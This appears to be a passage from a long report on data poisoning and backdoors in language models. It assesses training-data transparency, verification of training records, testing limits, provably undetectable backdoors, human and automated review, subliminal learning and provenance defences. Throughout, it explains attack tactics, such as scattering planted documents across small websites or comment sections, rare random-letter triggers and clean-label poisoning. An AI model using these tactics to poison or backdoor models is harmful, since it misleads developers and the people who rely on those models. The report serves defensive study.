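Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, looked for these summaries and found none from the leading developers by March 2026. They assessed five summaries for other models, and four passed. The best was for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, and the one that failed was for Microsoft's Phi. So small teams can comply, and a lack of resources can't explain why the large developers haven't. The Commission couldn't yet enforce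 the rule then. Its power to fine developers began on August 2, 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

A summary that fully complied with the rules still wouldn't expose a small attack. In a dataset the size of Olmo 3's, 250 planted documents would be about one in 15 million. If an attacker spread them over 250 small websites, the sites might all fall outside the top 10% of domains that the summary lists. If the attacker used comment sections, some of the domains might be listed, but they would be ordinary news sites and blogs with unsuspicious names. If the attacker put a false sentence in a snapshot of Wikipedia, the summary would list only "Wikipedia", not the sentence.

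A summary could still reveal a large source with a bad reputation. For example, Common Crawl held about 40,000 articles from the English-language Pravda site in late 2025, and someone who knew of the Pravda network might recognise the site's domain in a list. That reader would then have good reason to question the model's answers about Ukraine.

### Does the dataset match the model?

Even if a developer published what it said was its whole training set, a customer couldn't tell whether the developer had also trained the model on other data. Inspecting the model's parameters wouldn't settle this, because they don't contain a record of individual documents.

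Repeating the training and comparing the results would take as much computation as the original training, and two runs never produce exactly the same parameters because of small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method that takes less computation, in which the developer gives a trusted checker a record of the training. The record consists of the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. The checker then does three things.

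**Check the starting point and the order of the data.** Before training, the developer calculates a hash of every document and combines them into one number, called a seed:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) ∘ *H*(*d*<sub>2</sub>) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*<sub>*a*</sub>) ∘ *r*)

Here *H* is the hash function, *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>*a*</sub> are the documents, ∘ means joining the codes end to end, and *r* is a random number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order in which it processes the documents. Changing one letter of one document produces a completely different order. A developer therefore can't finish training and then invent a harmless dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

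**Look for traces of recent data.** A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than text it has never seen. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorisation = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on *d*)

The score should jump at the first checkpoint after training on *d*. If it doesn't, the developer may have faked the checkpoint or skipped the data. The checker needs to test only about 1% of the documents, and at that rate this test and the seed check together use about 1.3% of the computation used in the original training.

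The checker can repeat suspicious parts of the training by starting from one checkpoint, training on the data that supposedly came next, and seeing whether the result is close enough to the following checkpoint. This is the strongest test, but it also takes the most computation, so the checker can use it on only a few segments.

The team tried these tests on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with its training split into 18 segments. The tests caught several kinds of cheating. When the team joined two separate training runs together, the parameters jumped at the join. When the team hid the jump by inserting blends of the two models, the blends showed no trace of the data they had supposedly just learned from.

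Hidden extra data was harder to detect. The memorisation test can't find it, since the checker has no copy of the undeclared documents to test. The team detected additions of 5% and 50% to a single segment by noticing an unusually large change in the parameters and repeating that part of the training. But each segment held about 490 million tokens, so even the 5% addition was about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times the roughly 420,000 in the 250 documents from the gibberish experiments. Choi and colleagues say their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, and that it can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

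A more basic limitation is that this method only protects against a developer who lies, whereas in most data poisoning the developer is a victim who doesn't know about the planted text. An honest developer would declare the poisoned documents along with all the others, and every test would confirm that the model had trained on them. The customer would have a reliable list of several billion documents, some of them poisoned. The list is still worth having, because inspecting the data is of little use if the model was trained on something else.

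The method also requires access that no ordinary customer has. The checker needs the data, the code, the checkpoints and hardware that can reproduce parts of the training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which discusses a related method for checking that a model used only data from a public trust, notes that commercial concerns may make developers reluctant to reveal such records. Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on an isolated computer cluster that both the developer and the checker trust. A cryptographic proof could in principle establish which data a developer used, but Choi and colleagues judged this too slow to be practical for large models.

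Choi and colleagues' method doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because the developer can't commit in advance to data that the model generates during training.

### What testing can rule out

Without the data, an organisation can still test the model's answers. Suppose that it takes 10,000 requests at random from its normal work, has experts mark every answer, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this happening is

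(1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. The organisation can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most about 3 in 10,000 requests of this kind. (In general, *n* tests without a failure give a limit of about 3/*n*.) An organisation that sends a million such requests a year could still get up to 300 wrong answers.

The limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose one request in a million contains the trigger for a backdoor. A test of 10,000 random requests would have about a 1% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the organisation would need to test about three million requests. But if it handles five million requests a year, it should expect to encounter the trigger about five times.

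A rare trigger can do much more harm if an attacker can send it. Section one's imaginary invoice-checking model approved any invoice containing "harbour schedule nine". A supplier who knows the phrase can put it in every invoice, so its rarity in past invoices offers no protection.

Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents had no failures on 300 ordinary requests, so the rule above gives an upper limit of about 1% on their failure rate for such requests. But when the file-path trigger was present, the largest model issued the harmful command on about half of single attempts.

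Belief manipulation is easier to test for because it doesn't need a trigger. A hospital that uses 400 drugs can ask about the maximum dose of each one, in several wordings, and compare the answers with its own reference book. This would probably catch a wrong dose, whether it came from an attacker or a typing error. But it works only for subjects the hospital thinks to test and already knows the answers to.

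### Backdoors that no test can find

Better tests can't solve this problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that someone who trains a model for a customer can hide a backdoor that the customer has no practical way of finding. Their proof covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, for example by marking loan applications as approved or rejected.

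The first construction uses digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a software update comes from its maker. The maker can use a secret key to produce a signature for any message. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but producing a valid one without the secret key would take an impossibly long time.

The dishonest trainer starts with a normal classifier and adds a signature check. For each input, the modified classifier treats some of the data as a message and some as a signature. It gives the answer the attacker wants if the signature is valid, and the original classifier's answer otherwise. The attacker can use the secret key to change almost any input slightly so that it carries a valid signature. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers disagree.

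This proof assumes that the tester has limited computing power and that the signature scheme is secure. Much of internet security relies on the same assumptions. The proof also assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs. Someone who could examine the classifier's internal workings might notice the signature check.

The second construction removes that last assumption, but only for certain simple kinds of model. The attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training. Even a tester with the finished parameters and the training data can't tell the resulting model from a clean one in any reasonable time, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

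In both cases, the attacker does the training, so this is model poisoning under the definitions used here. The theorem doesn't show that a stranger could achieve the same thing by publishing web pages. It is hard to see how 250 documents could teach a language model the long, exact calculation needed to check digital signatures. The models in the second construction are also far simpler than a language model. The theorem rules out a general test that could certify any model as free of backdoors from its answers alone, but it leaves open the possibility of finding cruder backdoors, or finding traces of them by scanning a model's parameters.

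A data poisoner can get past random tests with something simpler, such as a trigger made of 20 random lowercase letters. There are about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> such strings, so a tester who tried a million a second would need around 600 trillion years to try them all. Real models may react to strings that merely resemble the trigger, which would make the search easier, but testers can't count on that.

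### Models with open data

An organisation can avoid some of these problems by choosing a model whose developer publishes the training data. Anyone can search Olmo 3's data for the name of a drug and see which doses appear near it, but a customer of OpenAI or Google can't do this for those companies' models. *Diagnosing our datasets* searched published data to count documents that link vaccines to autism.

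A developer can let anyone download a model's parameters (open weights) without publishing its training data (open data). DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the parameters of their models in the transparency index, but each earned only one of the index's five points on data properties, for disclosing the size of its dataset.

Open data also lets outsiders verify training without the developer's cooperation. Choi and colleagues ran some of their tests on Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, which publishes the checkpoints and the exact order of the training data. Recent data left a clearer trace in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million, which suggests that the memorisation test might work even better on large models.

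Attackers can study open data too. They can run Olmo 3's public filters on planted text, as Graf and colleagues did, and train a small model on a poisoned copy of the data to see whether the attack works before publishing anything.

It isn't clear how much this helps them. Rewording comments to suit the filters made no significant difference in Graf and colleagues' tests, though knowing which pages usually pass would probably help more. Someone attacking a closed developer has to guess, but can partly make up for this by posting more text. Secrecy therefore makes an attack take more work but doesn't prevent it, and it also stops outsiders from finding the poison afterwards.

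For a task that a modest model can do well, such as sorting letters by subject, open training data is an advantage. An organisation that needs the abilities of a frontier model can't currently choose one with open training data.

### Could audits and contracts do the job?

Buyers often rely on things they can't inspect. A hospital, for example, trusts the regulator's inspections and its contract with the supplier rather than analysing every medicine it gives to patients. Similarly, an AI developer could show its training data to an independent auditor in confidence, which would answer most of the objections about trade secrets and copyright.

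An auditor could check many things that a customer can't, such as whether the developer records where its data comes from, verifies the hashes of downloaded files, treats comments separately from articles, and limits who can change a dataset. Choi and colleagues add that an auditor who knows the training data can choose better tests for the finished model. Audits like this should make poisoning harder.

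But an auditor looking for the poison itself has a harder task than a laboratory testing medicine. In a well-mixed batch of syrup, a contaminant will appear in almost any sample, and the laboratory usually knows which contaminants to look for. A few hundred planted documents are not spread evenly through billions of others, and they may look like ordinary web pages. An auditor can report that the developer took sensible precautions, but can't honestly certify that the data is clean.

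Such audits also seem to be rare. At most two of the 13 companies in the transparency index earned the point for disclosing that an outside party had direct access to their training data. Others may allow access without saying so, but a customer can't rely on an undisclosed audit.

A developer could promise in a contract that its training data contains no poison, but it can't know whether that is true. A customer who wanted compensation would have to prove that a wrong answer came from planted text rather than an ordinary mistake, and outsiders can't prove that for the leading commercial models.

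A better contract would make the developer responsible for wrong answers whatever their cause. The two sides could agree on a set of questions and an acceptable error rate, and the developer could promise to warn customers if it discovered poisoned data. The customer would then not have to prove anything about the training data. But few organisations have the bargaining power to get such terms from a frontier developer, and the agreed questions would miss the same kinds of errors as any other test. The hospital would still have to notice that "80 mg" was wrong before anyone gave the drug to a patient.

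## What can people reviewing training data catch, and what do they miss?

People can look for planted text by reading the data, but pretraining datasets are far too long to read in full. The largest models in the gibberish experiments trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 195 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 13 million hours, or about 6,500 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Olmo 3's pretraining data is 23 times as long, and Graf and colleagues describe datasets of this size as "beyond what humans can scrutinize". People can still read a sample, and an organisation's own fine-tuning data may be short enough to read in full.

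### What a sample can show

Suppose that a share *p* of the documents is poisoned, and that a reviewer who reads a poisoned document recognises it with probability *r*. If the reviewer reads *n* documents chosen at random, the probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *pr*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The chance that any one document is both poisoned and recognised is *pr*, and the reviewer finds nothing only if this happens for none of the *n* documents reviewed. For a 95% chance of catching at least one poisoned document, *n* has to be about 3/(*pr*).

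If the 260 billion tokens make up 260 million documents and 250 of those are poisoned, *p* is just under one in a million. Even a reviewer who recognizes every poisoned document would have to read about 3.1 million documents for a 95% chance of finding one. At 1,000 tokens each, that would take one person 78 working years. A large company could hire 78 people for a year, but if 250 poisoned documents are enough at any dataset size, the sample has to grow with the dataset. A dataset with Olmo 3's 3.87 billion documents would need a sample of about 46 million.

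Reviewers can do much better if they guess correctly where to look. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of web pages. If the same share holds in the dataset and the attacker used only comments, a sample of about 106,000 pages with comment sections gives the same 95% chance, and one person could read it in less than three years. If the attacker published somewhere else, the sample won't help reviewers find the poisoned text.

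Reviewers have a much better chance of catching poison in fine-tuning data. If 100 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The chance of catching one falls to 78% if reviewers recognise only half of the poisoned examples they read. A sample can show that the data is poisoned, but it leaves most of the poisoned examples in place. To look for the rest, one person could read the whole set in about 67 hours, at 100 words per example.

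| Share of poisoned examples that reviewers recognise | Chance that a sample of 300 reveals at least one | Poisoned examples left after reading all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0 |
| 92% | 94% | 8 |
| 50% | 78% | 50 |
| 5% | 14% | 95 |

A reviewer who recognises 92% of poisoned examples is very likely to discover the attack, but may not stop it, because the examples they miss may be enough for it to work. Sun and colleagues needed only ten poisoned examples to change how their models wrote poems. Whether review stops an attack therefore depends mostly on *r*, the share of poisoned examples the reviewer recognises, which varies greatly with the kind of poison.

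### What people notice

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how well professionals spot poisoned images. They recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies and used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs. They made 16 sets of 1,000 images and poisoned 10% of the images in each, using a different attack for each set. A separate group of three people checked each set, deciding whether every image was clean and matched its label.

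The reviewers caught 92% of the poisoned images when the attack changed only the labels, and 89.2% against ten attacks that changed both the picture and the label. A wrong label, such as "ship" on a picture of a frog, is easy to spot even when the attacker has also altered the picture.

The reviewers also flagged 9% of the clean images. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples with 100 poisoned, reviewers with the same error rates would flag about 900 clean examples and 92 poisoned ones. An organisation that can spare a tenth of its data could discard everything the reviewers flag, but it couldn't conclude from a few flagged examples that somebody had attacked it.

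Poisoned examples that reviewers miss can also weaken an automatic filter if it uses the approved examples as its reference for clean data. Zeng and colleagues tested one such filter, which caught 99.95% of poisoned images when all 100 of its reference images were clean, but 3% when one of them was poisoned.

People are also good at noticing repetition. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) gave three software engineers samples of 375 pieces of code, about 5% of them poisoned. The engineers knew what data poisoning was but not what these attacks looked like. They found every poisoned piece when the attacker had inserted the same code each time, and 89% when the inserted code varied. One engineer said an error-handling statement had looked familiar and turned out to have appeared three times. A text search then found all the other copies within minutes. In pretraining data, recognising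 one of 250 copies of a fixed trigger could likewise make the rest easy to find.

The engineers failed against an attack that spread small changes across each program and varied them from one program to the next. The paper's percentages imply that there were about 15 poisoned samples, and that two engineers found one each and the third found none. They took 126 minutes on average, nearly three times as long as with the repeated code. One said he ended up flagging whatever code looked messy. Nearly all the samples they flagged were clean, so they did no better than chance. *SABER* (2024) reports a similar test with three graduate students, who also found fewer of the better-hidden examples and took longer over them.

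Three reviewers are too few to give a precise rate, but a larger test on ordinary text had similar results. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 students saw five texts at a time and tried to pick the one containing a trigger, judging only by how natural each text sounded. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For one backdoor, the trigger was an out-of-place sentence, and 97% of the students chose correctly. After the researchers reworded the sentence to fit its surroundings, only 44% did, and the backdoor still worked about as well. Only 24% chose correctly for another reworded sentence. When the trigger was a topic with no fixed wording, the students did worse than chance.

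This task was much easier than real review because the students knew that exactly one text in five was bad. It also used the texts that trigger a backdoor, and these can differ from the training examples that plant it.

### Sources and subject knowledge

A reviewer who recognises a disreputable source, such as the Pravda site, can exclude all of its articles without reading them. Reviewers have to catch false claims from other sources one at a time.

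Reviewers generally need to know the subject to catch a false claim. A pharmacist would question an example that gives the imaginary drug's highest safe dose as 80 mg, but a general annotator would probably accept it. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes errors that a specialist could recognise in the answer key of a medical test. In one, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, which gave a value that no living patient could have. An automated check found these errors, and physicians agreed with its criticism in all seven cases they reviewed. However, seven cases is a very small sample, and agreeing with a criticism is easier than finding the error unaided.

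Specialists are also expensive, and a general training set covers thousands of fields. Even a specialist in the right field may not be paying attention, as when dermatologists cited the invented eye disease in a journal article.

### Examples with nothing wrong in them

Some attacks use only correctly labeled examples. Researchers call these *clean-label* attacks, and Fendley and colleagues define them as attacks in which a person who inspects the poisoned data would find the labels correct.

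Suppose an attacker adds a faint pattern to some photographs of ships and leaves them labelled "ship". The model may learn to treat the pattern as a sign of a ship, and then classify a picture of a frog as a ship if it contains the same pattern. A reviewer who checks the labels in the training set won't catch this, because the altered photographs do show ships.

Zeng and colleagues included five attacks that changed only the picture, and their professional reviewers missed more than 86% of these poisoned images. Someone who flagged a tenth of the images at random would have missed about 90%, so the reviewers did barely better than chance. The study used only one collection of tiny images, and a faint pattern might be easier to see in larger ones.

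Later results suggest that people miss poisoned images even when the pictures are larger. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested 20 people on three image collections, two of them high-resolution. The participants, who had been told what backdoor triggers typically look like, had to pick the poisoned image from each group of five. They were right about one time in five, as they would have been by guessing.

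An attacker can also poison text by replacing words in correctly labelled sentences with synonyms. In *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021), three annotators tried to identify the machine-made sentences in a mix of 40 poisoned and 160 ordinary ones. They did worse on these poisoned sentences than on those from two other attacks. The labels did not help because they still matched what the sentences said.

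Training examples for a chatbot usually have answers instead of labels, and a harmful set can consist entirely of acceptable answers. The poisoned poems of Sun and colleagues are an example, since there is nothing wrong with a poem that mentions a country. Sun and colleagues describe their examples as indistinguishable from harmless ones, but they didn't ask people to look for them, and some would have been easy to find. In half of the 16 versions of the attack, the chosen word appeared in capitals, and in half of those it appeared five times per poem. A reviewer who read ten poems that each mentioned GUATEMALA five times would ask why. Versions that drew on a whole category, such as different years, would be harder to notice. With five mentions per poem, varied years also worked better than a single repeated year, with an average success rate of 77.9% compared with 64.5%.

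Reviewers have little chance of catching this kind of attack if they judge one example at a time, but a better chance if they compare all the poems and look for what they have in common.

### Text that teaches something it doesn't contain

Unlike the attacks described so far, *indirect poisoning* doesn't require the training data to contain any version of what the attacker wants the model to learn. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Winter Soldier* to help dataset owners prove that somebody had trained a model on their data. The method was meant to make the model give a secret response to a secret prompt, even though the data contained neither.

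The method relies on the way training works. Every piece of text pushes the model's parameters in some direction. The team calculated the direction *g*<sub>secret</sub> in which the secret prompt and response would push them, and then had a program search for other text whose direction *g*<sub>poison</sub> was as close to it as possible. The measure of closeness was

cos(*g*<sub>secret</sub>, *g*<sub>poison</sub>)

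which is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. Training on the substitute text then has part of the effect that training on the secret would have had.

The team scattered this text through the training data of new models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, where it made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. To test a model, they gave it the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among its most probable continuations. The tokenizer had a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, so a given token had a 0.04% chance of being in a model's top 20 by luck. For the largest model, the probability of such a good match by chance was about 1 in 10<sup>55</sup>. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change significantly.

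Someone who searched the training data for the secret wouldn't find it. But the substitute text is a jumble of unrelated words and fragments that any reader would recognise as rubbish, and a standard quality filter rejected every piece of it. A reviewer who found some of it would know that it didn't belong, but not what it was meant to teach the model. Bouaziz and colleagues admit that the method isn't stealthy enough to escape detection, and say that further work could improve this. The method also requires a lot of computing power and knowledge of the victim's tokenizer and model design.

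### Traits that pass through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a preference from data that looks completely unrelated to it, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. It has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
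2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

The student often names cats more than it did before. One answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

The effect normally requires the teacher and the student to be copies of the same model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the only difference between them at the start is the teacher's extra instruction. That instruction changes the teacher's internal calculations and, as a side effect, slightly changes which digits it chooses. Because the student has the same parameters, it can reproduce those digits by shifting its own calculations in the same direction, which also gives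 it the teacher's preference for cats. Nief and colleagues cite work showing that the signal lies in the few places where the teacher chooses a different digit than an ordinary model would. When researchers left those digits out of the training, the effect disappeared.

No human reviewer, however knowledgeable or attentive, could find any sign of cats in a list like "412, 533, 654", because the numbers mean nothing to a person.

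How much of a threat this poses is less clear. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but for only four animals in an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Nief and colleagues got it to work for more animals, but found it fragile. When the test began with the same standard instruction as the training data ("You are Qwen…"), the Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards. Without that instruction, the figure after training was about 13%. The effect was strongest at intermediate settings of LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and vanished when the team trained all of the model's parameters.

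The poisoned poems were also much less effective with full training than with LoRA. But LoRA is cheap and popular, so organisations that fine-tune a model on a small budget may be the most exposed. OpenAI does not say how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same limits apply to the models in which the effect was most reliable.

Later studies found other ways for traits to spread. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can also pick up a trait similar to the teacher's, so a tester who asks only about the original trait may miss the change. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained only on numbers also changed how they represented images. In 53 of 56 cases, their representations of unrelated pictures moved closer to the teacher's trait. The effect on answers varied widely. Students whose teacher favoured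 owls named owls as their favourite 9% of the time, compared with 65% for the colour crimson.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a biased model scored a student model's own answers but gave it no text. The student still picked up the biased model's preference in 18 of the 48 set-ups. The effects were small. To indicate their size, the paper gives a change of about 7% in how likely the student was to name one animal relative to another. A reviewer of that training data would see ordinary answers with slightly biased scores.

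### Hidden preferences in ordinary answers

An organisation is unlikely to train a chatbot on lists of random numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried a more realistic version with a public set of 52,000 everyday instructions. They told the teacher model to favour a particular person, country or religion, collected its short answers, and removed every answer that seemed to refer to the favoured subject. The remaining data looks like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. For instance, in the set meant to favour the United Kingdom, a request to explain what an API is gets the answer "A software intermediary."

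Unlike the number lists, these answers affected models from other families. After training on the set about the United Kingdom, GPT-4.1 named it about half the time when asked for its favourite country, while models trained on clean answers almost never did. The team suspects that models learn similar associations from the web, so subtle patterns of wording are linked to the same subject in all of them.

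Someone who knows what to look for can spot a few traces. One answer in the set about the United Kingdom listed "bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party, where an American would write "trash bags". But a model that knew the target and the method flagged less than 6% of the answers, and removing those answers did not stop the attack. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless, but they did not test whether other people would notice a pattern.

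The success of this attack depends on the share of poisoned examples in the dataset, not the number. In most of the experiments, every example came from the biased teacher, but when clean examples were mixed in, a set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. In the gibberish experiments, by contrast, the success of a backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples. An organisation can therefore weaken this attack by mixing a suspect dataset with plenty of its own examples, while one that relies on a single outside supplier is exposed to its full strength.

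### Tired, divided or dishonest reviewers

The detection rates above probably overstate how well human reviewers catch poisoned data, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 in a simulated airport baggage screening task. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the image and code studies, at least one example in 20 was poisoned. With 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, someone reading full time would come across one about every 26 years and have little reason to stay alert in between.

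Airports deal with this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A data team could similarly slip known bad examples into the reviewers' work. This would help keep reviewers attentive and give the team an estimate of *r*, though only for the kinds of poison the team knows how to imitate.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models in 2022, the people who ranked the models' answers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. At that rate, if an attacker swapped the better and worse answers in 100 of 10,000 pairs, a second reviewer would object to most of the swaps. The reviewer would also object to roughly 2,700 unaltered rankings, so the attack would look like ordinary disagreement.

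Careful review can still find a great deal, but it is slow. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes an audit of a well-known collection of scanned documents that non-specialists had originally categorized. Seven annotators spent about two years on the audit and found a wrong or uncertain label on 11.8% of the test pages. An automatic method estimated the error rate at 2–6% and found less than a quarter of the wrong labels, because it had learned from the same labels it was checking and picked up their mistakes. The annotators avoided this problem, but the test set has only 40,000 pages, and by the calculation above, reviewers would need to sample 3.1 million documents.

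People hired to review training data may use a language model to do the work. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33–46% of the crowdworkers they had paid to summarise medical abstracts did so, though the share may be different for checking labels, which isn't a writing task. If reviewers rely on a model, they may miss errors that a person would catch. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), AI judges missed about a third of the wrong image labels that a human annotator found in one collection, and almost all of them in another.

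A reviewer may also be the attacker. If 50 annotators write equal shares of a 10,000-example dataset, each contributes 200 examples, twice as many as the 100 poisoned ones in the calculation above. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied this kind of attacker, who aimed to make the finished model reveal other people's training examples. The attacker's contributions looked harmless and were difficult to filter out.

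An organisation can have each annotator's work checked by a second person, whom the annotator can't choose. This should help a lot against wrong labels. If two honest reviewers each miss 8% of wrong labels and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss less than 1% of them. But an insider who knows how the checks work can write examples that are each correct on their own, and the second reviewer would have no reason to reject them.

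## What do automated screening and records of origin add?

Software can check every document in a pretraining set, which would take people thousands of years. But each check looks for specific signs, such as an odd word or a changed file, which an attacker can often avoid. Li and colleagues divide defences against poisoning into those that remove suspicious examples before training, those that limit the harm during training, and those that examine the finished model. The last two kinds generally need full access to the model.

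### Filters that score documents

Draganov and colleagues built a simple filter that compared how often each word appeared in a suspect dataset and in a reference dataset, then flagged examples with unusually frequent words. They also used a small OpenAI model as a judge, which looked for suspicious themes in 1,000 examples and removed everything that matched them. Both methods caught every poisoned example from an older attack that used an invented word as its trigger. On a dataset about Israeli dishes from another attack study, the word filter caught none of the poisoned examples, but a judge given a description of the attack caught all of them.

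Neither method worked on the short, ordinary answers that carried a hidden preference. The word filter flagged 4–5% of these answers and 3.6% of clean ones. The judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned answers but 7.8% of the clean ones, so its flags did not indicate poisoning. Having another model paraphrase every answer usually weakened the poisoning's effect without stopping it.

Anomaly detectors learn what normal text looks like and flag whatever differs from it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested three of them, along with a model that rated the quality of each example. The poisoned examples resembled ordinary questions and answers about the dataset's subject, and most versions of these filters detected none of them.

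Another method removes the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that a model learns normal examples faster than poisoned ones. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on 10,000 examples, of which 1% taught a model to refuse certain requests. Deleting the half with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as random deletion would. Refusing was easier to learn than writing a full answer, so the poisoned examples didn't have unusually high loss.

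These filters looked for strange text or suspicious themes, and none of the tests used plausible factual errors. A judge model could check a page's claim against what it has learned, and would probably flag "80 mg" if hundreds of other pages in its training data gave "40 mg". But a planted claim is least likely to succeed on such a well-covered subject. Where little correct text exists, the judge may not have learned the right answer, or may have learned the false one from the same web pages.

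False alarms are also a problem in pretraining data. A filter that wrongly flagged 6% of Olmo 3's 3.87 billion documents would produce 232 million false alarms. One that wrongly flagged only one document in 100,000 would produce about 38,700, which one person could read in a year and a half. A filter with so few false alarms would make human review practical even if it caught only half of the poison, because finding a few planted documents could lead reviewers to the rest.

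### Removing duplicates

Developers remove duplicates mainly to save computation and to stop a model from memorising repeated text. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends it for similar reasons. Software can find exact copies by comparing hashes. To find near-copies, which may differ only in formatting or a few words, it has to measure how much text two documents share.

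Removing exact duplicates limits an attacker who publishes the same page many times. In the experiments on company preferences, the largest model was trained on each of 40 exchanges roughly 20,000 times. If someone published those copies as separate web pages, this filter would leave only 40. Removing duplicates would probably do little against the agent experiment's poison, which varied by topic and style.

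Comparing whole pages also misses a comment copied onto many different pages. If two unrelated pages of 1,000 tokens contain the same 50-token comment, they share less than 3% of their combined text. This is probably why removing duplicates had no effect on the comments that Graf and colleagues planted. A developer could compare paragraphs instead, but would also flag cookie notices, famous quotations and other harmless repetition.

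### Hashes, signatures and ledgers

A hash lets a developer detect whether a file has changed since the hash was recorded. A digital signature also shows whose key was used to sign that version. The NSA guidance recommends that data owners sign the original and that anyone who revises it sign the new version. It also recommends keeping a ledger of changes that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. The developer should check the database's certificate before each training run and stop if the check fails.

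Records of origin protect against someone who replaces a picture on an expired web domain or secretly edits a stored dataset. After an attack, a developer who finds one poisoned example can also use them to trace which supplier or annotator it came from and what else that source contributed.

But, as with the Wikipedia snapshots, a matching hash doesn't show that a document was true when someone recorded it, and neither does a signature. A pharmacist's signature on a list of doses shows that the list was signed with the pharmacist's key, but the list may still contain a typing error. The guidance says that content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, give context for judging whether a file is authentic but don't establish that its content is true.

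Ordinary web pages pose a more basic problem because there is usually no trusted original to compare them with. A change to a page may be an attack, a correction or a new advertisement. The guidance therefore suggests relying on agreement between sources. For example, a developer could accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites.

Keeping a statement in the training text only if more than one site publishes it would stop an attacker who controls one site but not one who controls hundreds, as the Pravda network does. To stop the second attacker, the developer would have to count independent owners instead of web addresses. The rule would also exclude true statements that only one source has published. If a regulator halved a drug's safe dose, its announcement would at first be the only page with the right figure.

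### Splitting the data among voting models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It splits the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each. A hash of each example determines which part it joins, so adding an example can't move any of the others. The models vote on the answer.

Each poisoned example enters only one part and can change at most one vote. Suppose that 60 of 100 models choose "approve" for an invoice, 30 choose "reject" and 10 choose something else. Changing one vote from "approve" to "reject" narrows the gap by two. The number of added examples that certainly can't change the result is

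⌊(*n*<sub>1</sub> − *n*<sub>2</sub> − *t*) / 2⌋

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the votes for the two leading answers, *t* is 1 if the second answer would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 60 votes against 30 and ties going to "reject", this gives 14. After 14 changed votes, "approve" still leads by 46 to 44, but a fifteenth could produce a tie. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may join another.

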